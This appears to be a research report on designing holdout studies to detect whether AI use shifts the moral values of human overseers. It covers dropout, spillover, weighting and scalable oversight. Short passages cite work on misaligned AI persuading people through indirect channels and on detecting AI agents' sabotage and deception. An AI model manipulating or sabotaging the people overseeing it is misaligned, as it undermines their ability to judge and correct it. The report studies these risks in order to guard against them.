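Many people would give up AI for a few weeks if paid, but skilled professionals who use it every day are becoming hard to recruit even for studies that would take it away half the time. People who have never taken up AI are easier to find, but they differ from overseers in age, education and attitudes to technology, so their values might change differently even if AI had no influence on anyone.

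### Programmers who did not want to work without AI

The most telling evidence on professionals comes from research on productivity. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, studied whether AI makes experienced open-source programmers faster. In its first experiment, using data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). It began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but announced in February 2026 that the results of that experiment were unreliable.

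The second experiment included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. Developers chose tasks from their own projects and described each one in advance. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took.

METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those it surveyed, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks for which METR had disallowed AI, and one finished none of them.

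METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take 10 hours with or without AI, and the other five take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Across all ten, AI cuts the average time from 15 hours to 6. If the developer submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will find no benefit. The estimate will also be too low if the developers who refuse to take part are the ones AI helps most.

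METR believes the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to account for the missing work using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. It estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, but it cut the pay at the same time, so nobody knows how many would have stayed for $150.

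A holdout study would probably lose the heaviest AI users too. If values drift more with heavier use, the study will then understate how far a company's overseers have drifted.

### Which of METR's remedies would last for years?

Of the six other ways METR suggests to study productivity, giving everyone fixed tasks is the most useful for a long study of values. If both groups have to answer the same moral questions, nobody can hold back the cases they would rather not judge without AI.

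METR also suggests shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay. Higher pay would also help a holdout study, but a short experiment cannot measure a slow change in values. Records of AI use could show how much exposure each overseer had, but not what they would have valued without it. Asking overseers to guess this in a questionnaire is unlikely to help, since METR has found developers' estimates of their own speedup unreliable. METR's automated tests of AI agents would not help either, because they measure what the AI can do.

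The remaining suggestion is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. A study of values has to randomize people because they carry their values from one task to the next. But METR expects this design to deter even more developers and to give less precise estimates.

### What it costs to keep people away from AI

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They estimated that half would accept about $11. The average price was much higher, at $124.50, because some people valued AI highly, and 12% refused even $500. The median price was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, and about $9 higher for people who used AI at work. The offers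 were hypothetical, and the researchers note that a year without AI may cost more than twelve times as much as a month.

A company that offered everyone the same small sum would recruit mainly light users of AI. To recruit people who resemble its overseers, it would have to pay far more, which raises questions about fair pay and consent.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, actually paid people to stop using AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, then randomly assigned each person to abstain for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked common AI assistants' websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

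Of the people assigned to two weeks, 86% completed the final survey, and 81% of those had fully complied, so only about 70% of the original group did both. If people lapsed at the same rate every two weeks, fewer than 1% would get through a year without using AI. The real figure would be higher because some people are more determined than others, but a company should expect many lapses.

Giving up AI also changed people's social lives. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues for help instead of a chatbot. If those extra conversations affect moral views, they will contribute to any gap between abstainers and current users, even if nothing an AI wrote has changed anyone's mind.

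Someone asked to abstain for years might also worry about their career. Working with little AI is still common in the United States, where only 28% of employees use it at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). But *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (Human Resources Director, 2026) cites Gallup data showing that non-users are more likely to lose their jobs, especially in technology. Avoiding AI may not be the cause. Only 1% of laid-off workers blamed AI or automation (Revell, 2026, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*), and AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already (Jones, 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*). Even so, fear of losing a job could put off recruits, and a layoff could end someone's participation.

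### When people leave partway through

People who refuse before random assignment are missing from both groups, so the comparison is still fair for those who joined, although it may not apply to those who refused. People who leave after assignment are a bigger problem because their leaving can make the groups differ.

In the earlier worked example, the exposed overseers' average rating rose by 8 points and the holdout's by 3. Suppose they were rating how acceptable it is to confide in a chatbot, and a quarter of the holdout leave because they have warmed to AI. If the leavers' ratings rose by 9 points and everyone else's by 1, the whole holdout rose by 3, but the company can measure only the 1-point rise among those who stayed. It will estimate a drift of 7 points instead of 5.

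The holdout will not necessarily lose more people than the exposed group. In the ChatGPT trial, 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The difference in pay may explain this, since those who complied received $5.71 for one day and $80 for two weeks.

Researchers can calculate how much uneven dropout might affect a result. In two of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the dropout rate differed between conditions. The team used Lee bounds and found that dropout could not explain the AI's advantage. In this method, researchers remove people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have the same retention rate. They do this once by removing the highest scorers and once by removing the lowest, and the two resulting estimates are the bounds.

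Suppose 95% of exposed overseers stay but only 75% of the holdout do. If changes in people's ratings follow a bell curve with the variance assumed earlier, an estimated drift of 5 points has bounds of about −1 and 11, before allowing for sampling error. If 90% of the holdout stay, the bounds narrow to about 3 and 7. It may therefore be better to spend money on keeping people in the holdout than on recruiting a larger one.

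Lee bounds also assume that assignment to the holdout doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely. This may be false for overseers. An AI enthusiast might quit the holdout to use AI, while someone who dislikes AI might quit the exposed group to avoid it.

### Who still doesn't use AI

A company that cannot persuade AI users to stop could recruit people who never started. They made up 28% of American adults in the Rutgers survey of August 2026. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger share in February, when 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they never use chatbots. The surveys asked different questions, and some of Pew's non-users may have tried a chatbot once and given up. The number of non-users is falling quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of adults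 who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, although a change in the question's wording makes the latest rise less certain.

The table gives the share of each group that uses chatbots, from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026).

| Group | Use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
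| Upper income | 66% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 50% |

Non-users are therefore older and poorer than users on average, but no more likely to belong to one party. The table does not cover religion, which often shapes people's views on moral questions such as euthanasia, so a company would need to ask recruits about it.

*Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 230 people online and compared regular users of chatbots with people who rarely or never used them. People with doctorates or professional degrees were nearly three times as likely to be regular users as people without a two-year degree. Rural people and women were less likely to be regular users. Non-adopters were 60% more likely than regular users to name caring for others among their most important tasks.

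Never-users are especially rare where developers look for raters. In September 2025, Zhou's team checked 500 American workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and found that fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. At that rate, a company would have to screen more than 8,000 workers to find 400 never-users, and more to allow for dropout.

People who don't use chatbots may still read what AI writes. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, while 49% use chatbots. At least 11% of adults therefore read the summaries without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of those who don't use one.

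### Objectors and people who never got round to it

When Pew asked people who don't use chatbots for their major reasons, 60% said they weren't interested, 54% were concerned about their personal information, and 45% did not trust chatbots to be accurate. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026), a blog post for the company Inflection AI, found a similar distrust of AI and its makers among 100 non-users. Overseers have to judge how AI systems treat privacy and truth, so a holdout group of objectors would be people who avoid AI because of their views on what the study measures.

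Other non-users have no objection to AI. Zhou's team interviewed 23 non-adopters and found that many wanted to use chatbots but struggled with new technology or had nobody to teach them. People who use AI also don't necessarily approve of it. Pew found that adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

People who haven't got round to using AI would make a better baseline than objectors, since they did not choose to avoid it on moral grounds. But they are more likely to start using it during the study. Objectors are more likely to stay away, and 40% of Pew's non-users said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot within a year. A company may therefore have to choose between a holdout group that resembles its overseers and one that keeps avoiding AI.

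Objectors could also break the assumption of parallel trends, because they may react differently than overseers to news about AI. An objector who hears about a privacy scandal may become much stricter, while an overseer who has seen many such failures may hardly react. The company might then blame the overseers' use of AI for a gap that came from the objectors' reaction to the news.

### What weighting and matching can fix

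Weighting makes a holdout resemble the overseers by counting some members more than others. It works well for characteristics the company has recorded. For example, confidence in AI fell by 12 points among Democrats and rose by 11 among Republicans in the Rutgers surveys. Suppose a holdout is 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans, while the overseers are evenly split. If confidence in both groups changed only along these party lines, it would fall by 5.1 points in the holdout and 0.5 among the overseers. This gap would look like a drift of almost 5 points, but weighting the holdout to an even split would remove it.

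Large adjustments make the estimate less precise. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size,

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each person's weight. Suppose 80% of overseers have a postgraduate degree but only 40 of the 400 people in the holdout do. Those 40 each need a weight of 8, and the other 360 need a weight of about 0.22. The effective sample size is then only 62. With 400 exposed overseers and the same assumptions as before, the smallest reliably detectable drift rises from about 3 points to almost 6.

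Matching means pairing each overseer with a similar person in the holdout group. This makes the comparison easy to check, but some overseers may have no counterpart. If every programmer under 35 has used AI, no statistical technique can find an unexposed match for an overseer from that group.

Matching people on their first moral rating can also create the appearance of drift. Suppose objectors rate a practice 40 on average and overseers rate it 50, and the company picks objectors who happened to answer 50. If the correlation between two ratings is 0.7, regression to the mean will bring those objectors' average down to about 47 next time, while the overseers stay at 50, leaving a 3-point gap that looks like drift. Matching people on traits such as age and occupation would be better.

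Neither technique can correct for unmeasured differences, such as people's reasons for avoiding AI. A company should therefore use weighting mainly to adjust for dropout from a randomized study, and should be much less confident in it when everyone in the holdout chose to avoid AI.

### The Amish and other communities that restrict technology

Some communities already limit members' contact with AI. The best known are the Amish, a Christian group of roughly 400,000 people, most in the United States. Local churches decide which technologies members may use, and many prohibit grid electricity and the internet at home. Many Haredi Jewish communities encourage phones that cannot connect to the internet.

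These communities have advantages as holdouts. Their restrictions are older than chatbots, so members did not join because they disliked AI. Family and neighbours follow the same rules, which makes the rules easier to keep for decades and reduces second-hand exposure, although many members do business with outsiders.

But the Amish are poor matches for professional overseers. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, and few Amish adults do work that resembles evaluating software or medical advice. Weighting cannot solve this, because there may be no Amish radiologists or programmers to weight.

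Their values are also likely to change at a different pace. The Amish restrict technology partly to protect their way of life from outside influence, so they would probably not follow a change in public opinion such as the rise in support for same-sex marriage. If their ratings in the worked example stayed at 50 while the rest of society's rose by 3 points, the company would estimate the overseers' drift at 8 points instead of 5, wrongly attributing 3 points of ordinary social change to AI.

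Comparing two groups within such a community would be more informative than comparing the community with overseers, because the groups would share a religion, a level of schooling and a way of life. If one Amish church allowed its members to use AI at work and a similar church nearby did not, researchers could follow both, provided that members agreed. The result would apply to Amish workers rather than to overseers in general, and the churches might have made different choices because their values were already diverging.

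Retired professionals may be a more practical source of recruits. More than three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over do not use chatbots. A retired doctor or editor also has training that most non-users lack, and no employer requiring them to use AI. They would still be older than most overseers, and the highly educated ones may be more likely to have tried AI. A company could reduce the age difference by including some working overseers of the same age in the exposed group.

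## What happens when AI influence reaches the holdout second-hand?

When AI influence reaches the holdout group second-hand, the group's members drift along with the exposed overseers, so the gap between the groups understates the effect of AI. If the holdout receives nearly all of the effect, the gap almost disappears, however far both groups have drifted.

Statisticians use "no interference" to mean the assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on who else receives the treatment. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that this assumption usually fails for infectious diseases. Vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours, so a trial that compares the two can make a good vaccine look weak. Values can spread in a similar way. An overseer who has adopted a view of privacy from a chatbot may argue for it over dinner with a holdout member who has never used a chatbot.

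### Web pages and news

The best measurements of second-hand exposure are of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots of the public web taken between 2019 and 2026. They ran AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text existed. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

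| Type of page | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the fewest important links to them | 27.5% |
| Sites with the most | 11.6% |

These figures count every page equally, however many people read it. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the best-connected sites, which hold only about 4% of the pages and have relatively little AI text. Ordinary readers therefore probably see less AI text than the 24% figure suggests. The figures also include pages that AI only revised, where the opinions may still be the human author's.

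News is less affected, or was until recently. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, published in summer 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. AI text is harder to avoid in search engines, since more American adults read AI search summaries than use chatbots, according to the Pew figures given earlier. A holdout member would need a search engine without summaries, or none at all.

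### Friends, colleagues and changed speech

About half of American adults use chatbots. If each of a person's five closest contacts had a 49% chance of using one, there would be only a 3% chance that none of them did. The real chance is higher because friends tend to resemble each other, but few people outside places like Amish settlements can have a social circle without AI. Giving up AI may increase second-hand contact with it. In the trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop, some participants took their questions to friends or colleagues, who could have asked a chatbot. No one appears to have measured how much moral influence AI has on people through their contacts.

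There is better evidence that AI has changed how people talk. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended with data up to 2026). They tracked words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same course before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers in science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than estimated (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was only 9% in a sample from all categories, and there was a slight fall in sports podcasts.

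The team also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor, but their evidence that AI influence reaches a holdout second-hand is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The podcasters may have picked up the words by using ChatGPT themselves, and the team relies on a computer simulation to argue that the words also reach people with no direct contact. A person who says "delve" also doesn't necessarily share ChatGPT's morals. The experiment does show that people can absorb an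 AI's habits without noticing, so holdout members may not be able to report their own exposure accurately.

### Holdout members who use AI anyway

Some holdout members will be influenced first-hand, because they will use AI despite agreeing not to, as participants in the ChatGPT trial did. Recruiting never-users online also invites false claims, and genuine never-users are so rare that even a low rate of false claims can fill much of the holdout with users. Suppose 5% of the workers on a recruitment site have never used a chatbot, and 5% of the rest say they haven't in order to get a well-paid place in the study. Of every 10,000 workers, 500 would be genuine never-users and 475 would falsely claim to be, so almost half of the apparent never-users would be users.

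### How much the gap shrinks

Let N be the natural shift, and let T be the full effect of AI on overseers, including whatever reaches them second-hand. The exposed overseers change by N + T. If the holdout receives a fraction c of the effect, it changes by N + cT. The difference-in-differences is then

(N + T) − (N + cT) = (1 − c)T

In the worked example, the gap is 5 points, so if c is 0.25, the true effect is 5 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7 points. AI would then account for 1.7 points of the holdout's 3-point rise, and the natural shift would be only 1.3.

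The table repeats the calculation for other values of c. The last column gives the smallest true effect that a study with 400 people per group could reliably detect, under the same assumptions as before.

| c | True effect behind a gap of 5 | Implied natural shift | Reliably detectable true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | +3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 | +1.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | −2.0 | 6.1 |
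| 0.75 | 20.0 | −12.0 | 12.3 |
| 0.9 | 50.0 | −42.0 | 30.7 |

Larger groups can restore the lost sensitivity, but the number of people needed is proportional to 1/(1 − c)², so at a c of 0.75 each group would need 6,400 people instead of 400. When c reaches 1, no sample size helps because there is no gap to find. If AI had moved every overseer by 20 points and c were 0.95, the gap would be 1 point, and the study with 400 people per group would probably find no significant difference. A null result therefore cannot show that overseers' values are safe from AI unless the company also has good evidence that c is small.

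A gap that shrinks over time can be equally misleading. Suppose the true effect is 8 points after two years, when c is 0.2, and 12 points after six, when c is 0.6. The gap would fall from 6.4 points to 4.8, and the company might conclude that its overseers were recovering.

Second-hand influence could push the holdout in the opposite direction from the overseers, although the formula assumes it pushes both the same way. After its initial rise, use of "delve" fell to about 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts, as the public came to recognise it as an AI word and OpenAI's newer models used it less. If holdout members react against AI's values, as some speakers may have reacted against its vocabulary, c is negative and the gap overstates the true effect. At a c of −0.2, a gap of 5 points would come from a true effect of 4.2 points. c could also differ between moral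 questions.

If second-hand influence affects both groups equally, the difference between them still shows the added effect of using AI directly in a society where it is widespread, much as Facebook's holdout did for ads. That can help a company decide whether to give its raters an AI assistant, but it doesn't measure how far AI as a whole has shifted their values.

### A cancer trial whose control group was screened

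Doctors have already had to interpret a large trial in which the control group received much of the treatment. Between 1993 and 2001, the American PLCO trial randomly assigned 76,685 men either to usual care or to organised screening for prostate cancer, which included a yearly blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). *Prostate Cancer Screening in the Randomized Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2012) reported 158 deaths from prostate cancer in the screening group and 145 in the control group after 13 years. The death rate in the screening group was 1.09 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.36), so there was no sign that screening saved lives.

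But American doctors were already offering PSA tests widely, and nobody stopped the control group from having them. Andriole and colleagues estimated that 52% of the control group was being screened by the last round, and described the trial as a comparison of organised with opportunistic screening. Even so, the trial was a major part of the case when the US Preventive Services Task Force, a government-backed panel, recommended against routine PSA testing in 2012.

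In 2016 a group including the urologists Jonathan Shoag and Jim Hu re-examined questionnaires from men in the control group. The original report had counted a man as tested only if he'd had a PSA test in the past 12 months as part of a routine physical exam. When the group included other tests, more than 80% of the men had been tested during the trial, according to Targeted Oncology's *New Analysis of Screening Data Questions Current USPSTF PSA Recommendations*. In an interview for Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Used for Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines is Flawed, Physicians Say*, Shoag and Hu called the trial's results "uninterpretable".

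A year later, in *Reconciling the effects of screening on prostate cancer mortality in the ERSPC and PLCO trials*, Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017) managed to interpret the PLCO results by measuring how intensively each group had been screened, instead of treating the groups as screened and unscreened. Their measure was lead time, roughly how much earlier men were diagnosed than they would have been without screening. They estimated the unscreened baseline from American diagnosis rates in 1986, just before PSA screening began. They also used data from ERSPC, a European trial that had less screening in its control group and had found a 21% reduction in prostate cancer deaths.

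Across the two trials, each additional year of lead time was associated with a 7 to 9% lower risk of dying from prostate cancer. This implies that screening as done in the PLCO trial reduced the risk by 27 to 32% compared with no screening. Tsodikov and colleagues found no evidence that screening worked differently in the two trials.

Dilution probably does not explain the whole null result. Andriole and colleagues cite an estimate that the control group was screened about half as intensively as the screening group. If screening reduces deaths by 30% and the control group received half of that benefit (on a logarithmic scale), the trial should still have found about 16% fewer deaths in the screening group. The 13-year confidence interval narrowly excludes a reduction that large. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* (2026) summarises the latest results, in which deaths were 7% lower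 in the screening group, with an interval from 19% lower to 8% higher, which includes a 16% reduction. Chance may have contributed to the 13-year result, or the control group may have received more than half of the benefit.

The example also shows that c depends on how much exposure the holdout gets, not just on how many of its members have had any. More than 80% of the control group had at least one test, yet the group's screening was perhaps half as intensive as the treatment group's. Similarly, a holdout whose members all read an occasional AI-edited article could still have a low c.

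Contamination also tends to grow during a long study. *Prostate-specific antigen testing and opportunistic prostate cancer screening* estimated that 10% of the men eligible for a later British trial would have been screened outside it after five years, 23% after ten and 36% after fifteen. AI is spreading much faster than screening did in that estimate.

### Isolating whole communities

If people mainly influence those around them, researchers can assign whole groups, rather than individuals, to a condition. They can then replace the assumption of no interference with a weaker one, partial interference, which allows people to influence others in their own group but not in other groups. A company could keep AI out of an entire office so that no holdout member sits next to a user. It could extend the ban to employees' homes if their families agreed to take part.

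This would remove some of the influence from colleagues and relatives, but not the influence of web pages, newspapers and search engines, which reach every office. It also costs precision, as assigning whole teams does. Suppose the holdout consists of four communities of 100 people, and the rating changes of any two people in the same community again have a correlation of 0.05. The 400 people then provide only as much information as

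400 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 67

independent people. If the exposed group has the same structure, the smallest reliably detectable gap rises from about 3 points to at least 7.5.

### Varying the share of people who use AI

A two-stage design measures spillover instead of trying to prevent it. Researchers first randomly choose what share of each group will receive the treatment, then randomly choose which members receive it. Some groups receive none, and their members are called pure controls. Hudgens and Halloran worked out the design's statistical basis in 2008, and Baird, Bohren and colleagues developed it further in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2017).

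Suppose a company does this with its teams of overseers. Some teams have no AI users, and in others half the members use AI. The figures are invented, but the second row matches the worked example.

| Team | Change among non-users | Change among users |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | +1 | none to measure |
| Half use AI | +3 | +8 |

Users differ from non-users in the same teams by 5 points, as before, and from the pure controls by 7. Non-users in mixed teams moved 2 points further than the pure controls, so they received 2/7 of the full effect, and c is about 0.29. The average effect across a mixed team is 4.5 points, which is the relevant figure if the company trains its system on the whole team's verdicts.

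Baird and colleagues describe two ways in which comparing treated and untreated people in the same group can hide an effective treatment. With measles, vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ greatly when few people are vaccinated, but hardly at all when nearly everyone is, because the unvaccinated are then protected too. With intestinal worms, treated people soon catch worms again from untreated neighbours, so treated and untreated people hardly differ at any level of coverage, even though treating everybody works. Moral norms might spread in either way. If people mostly adopt whatever view prevails in their office, AI users and non-users will hardly differ at any level of AI use.

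Evaluations of job training can make the opposite error and overstate the effect. If a programme helps its trainees get jobs that other people would have had, trainees do better than non-trainees while total employment stays the same. Similarly, if the non-users in an office reacted against the users by moving away from their values, the gap between the two groups would be larger than the effect of AI on the users.

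Researchers have used designs of this kind to study cash transfers, school vouchers and help with finding work, according to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026). *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras that randomly assigned villages to have different shares of their households take part in a health programme, then chose households within each village. Varying the share let the researchers also estimate the programme's effect on neighbours who did not take part.

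Varying the share of users makes the simple comparison between treated people and pure controls less precise. If a company has no AI-free teams, it can still measure how non-users' values change as the share of users rises. Baird and colleagues calculate that, with two levels of use and no correlation between teammates, the best shares are about 15% and 85%. Estimating what would happen at 0% then requires an assumption about the shape of the trend below 15%.

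A more serious problem is that even the pure controls live in a society that uses AI. The experiment can measure influence between teammates, but not influence from the web, the news and people at home. In the example, some of the pure controls' 1-point rise could be due to AI. If so, the estimate of 0.29 is too low, and the true effect is more than 7 points.

### Keeping exposure diaries

Holdout members could record their contact with AI, including contact through articles, search results and other people. The trouble with the PLCO questionnaires shows how much definitions matter. If the diary's only question were "Did you use a chatbot today?", it would miss the AI summary at the top of a search page and the advice a friend got from Claude and passed on.

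Members also cannot report AI text that they do not recognise. A company could supplement their diaries by running AI detectors on the pages they visit, if they consent to such close monitoring. Visokay and colleagues warn that detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the company should use them to estimate a group's average exposure, not to accuse anyone of cheating.

The company should also keep members who admit to using AI in the analysis. Removing them could bias the comparison in the same way as dropout. It can include them in the estimate of c instead. If a fifth of the holdout uses AI as heavily as the overseers do, and the rest receive a quarter of the effect second-hand, then

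c = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

and a gap of 5 points implies a true effect of about 8.3.

The one-quarter figure is the weak point of this calculation because diaries measure contact, not influence. Tsodikov and colleagues could relate screening to deaths because they had two trials with different amounts of contamination. A company could try something similar by shielding several holdouts to different degrees. If the better-shielded groups drifted less, the trend would help show how much influence a given amount of contact has.

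### Reporting a range for c

Since nobody is likely to know c exactly, the company should report estimates of the true effect for a range of plausible values. If c is between 0.1 and 0.5, a gap of 5 points implies a true effect between 5.6 and 10 points. Adding the sampling error for 400 people in each group widens the range to about 3 to 14 points.

A company can sometimes narrow the range using what it knows about the natural shift. If the company in the worked example is confident that society would not have turned against the practice without AI, it can treat the natural shift as at least zero. The true effect then cannot exceed the exposed overseers' 8-point rise, and c cannot exceed 0.375. That confidence needs independent support, because public opinion sometimes reverses, as it did on same-sex marriage.

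Dilution weakens a null result much more than a positive one. If c is between 0 and 1, a clear gap still shows that AI has an effect and in which direction. The true effect is at least as large as the gap. Huszár and colleagues applied this reasoning to connected users on Twitter. But if the gap is zero, give or take 3 points, the true effect could be as large as 6 points in either direction when c is 0.5, and 30 points when c is 0.9.

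### Can a determined person avoid AI?

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that people may be unable to avoid AI influence even if they try. In its example, a politician's AI wants to turn them against a trusted adviser. The same suspicion reaches the politician through their chief of staff, a think-tank report and emails from constituents, all of which trace back to that AI, so refusing to talk to it would not help much. The essay predicts that people who try to keep their judgment independent will find it increasingly hard to tell whether AI has shaped a memo, a web page or a video. Dai had the same worry about people who unknowingly pass on an AI's words.

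The best reply is that a holdout only has to receive much less AI influence than the overseers do, and exposure is still uneven enough to make that possible. A person who reads government and university websites instead of commercial ones sees about a fifth as many pages containing AI text. They can read old books and work in an office that has agreed not to use chatbots. The essay also assumes an AI that is trying hard to persuade people of particular falsehoods, whereas an AI-edited page about roof repairs probably has little effect on anyone's view of privacy.

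This reply is strongest if influence depends on how much AI text people read, and weaker if AI changes what a whole society considers normal, because people absorb norms from everyone they meet. It also weakens as AI spreads. Even the share of .gov pages with AI text rose from 2.5% in early 2024 to 5.8% in August 2026. A company that wants a holdout with a low c would do better to start one now than in five years, and should expect c to rise throughout the study.

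## Can people who do not use AI judge AI-era work?

People who do not use AI can probably judge whether an AI system manipulated someone or put them in danger, but they are likely to struggle when the answer depends on how the system works. The better a company isolates a holdout group, the less its members know about the tasks, tools and social habits that overseers now judge. If the holdout group and the overseers then disagree, the cause may be the holdout group's ignorance rather than a difference in values.

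A difference-in-differences removes the effect of any ignorance that stays constant, but the holdout's ignorance will probably grow as AI changes. Suppose that by the later round of the worked example, holdout members misunderstand the practice and would rate it 4 points higher if they knew the facts. An informed holdout's rating would have risen by 7 points instead of 3, so only 1 of the 5 points in the gap would come from a difference in values.

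Holdout members' ignorance of AI can also hide drift. Someone who does not know that an AI agent can store a customer's confidential information indefinitely may approve of conduct they would otherwise reject. If overseers know about this storage and have come to tolerate it, the two groups will give similar ratings despite having different values.

### Where unaided people do well and badly

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority verdicts of unaided people with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows the share of correct answers on three of the tests and overall.

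| Test | Unaided people | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Social deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| All 952 questions | 49.9% | 68.9% |

People did about as well as the AI at spotting social deception but much worse on the technical tests. The deception and sabotage tests had only about 60 questions each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

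Shi and colleagues found that unaided people were also good at recognising physical danger. Their raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, committees of three correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Anthropic's Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. The committees were also overcautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted.

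Unaided committees did badly on a set of fairness questions, which asked when the law or medical practice calls for treating groups of people differently. On the 58 test questions, they were right 37.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% for Sonnet. The answers came from legislation and medical sources that most people have not read, so a company that gave such questions to a holdout could easily mistake a lack of legal knowledge for a different view of fairness.

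These results are only a rough guide to which cases a holdout could judge. Shi's team used Xu and colleagues' findings to write rules that sent questions about manipulation and everyday fraud to people and most technical questions to AI. An AI system that applied the rules did no better on average than people alone or AI alone.

The raters in both studies also worked without AI help but had already been exposed to AI. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, where nearly everyone has used a chatbot. People who had never used one might know less about what AI agents do, and so do worse on the technical tests.

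### Sandwiching and what followed it

Researchers have studied how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the AI's ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor. Doctors would then check the advice.

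Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story that they had no time to read in full. The researchers used an answer key in place of the experts. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the AI alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment had only five people per task, and the researchers left out one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help.

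Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they did not. This strategy improves scores as long as the AI is usually right, but it does not catch the AI's mistakes. In support of this explanation, conversations that led to correct answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 participant turns compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. However, the longer conversations may simply reflect harder questions, and the pattern did not appear in the story questions.

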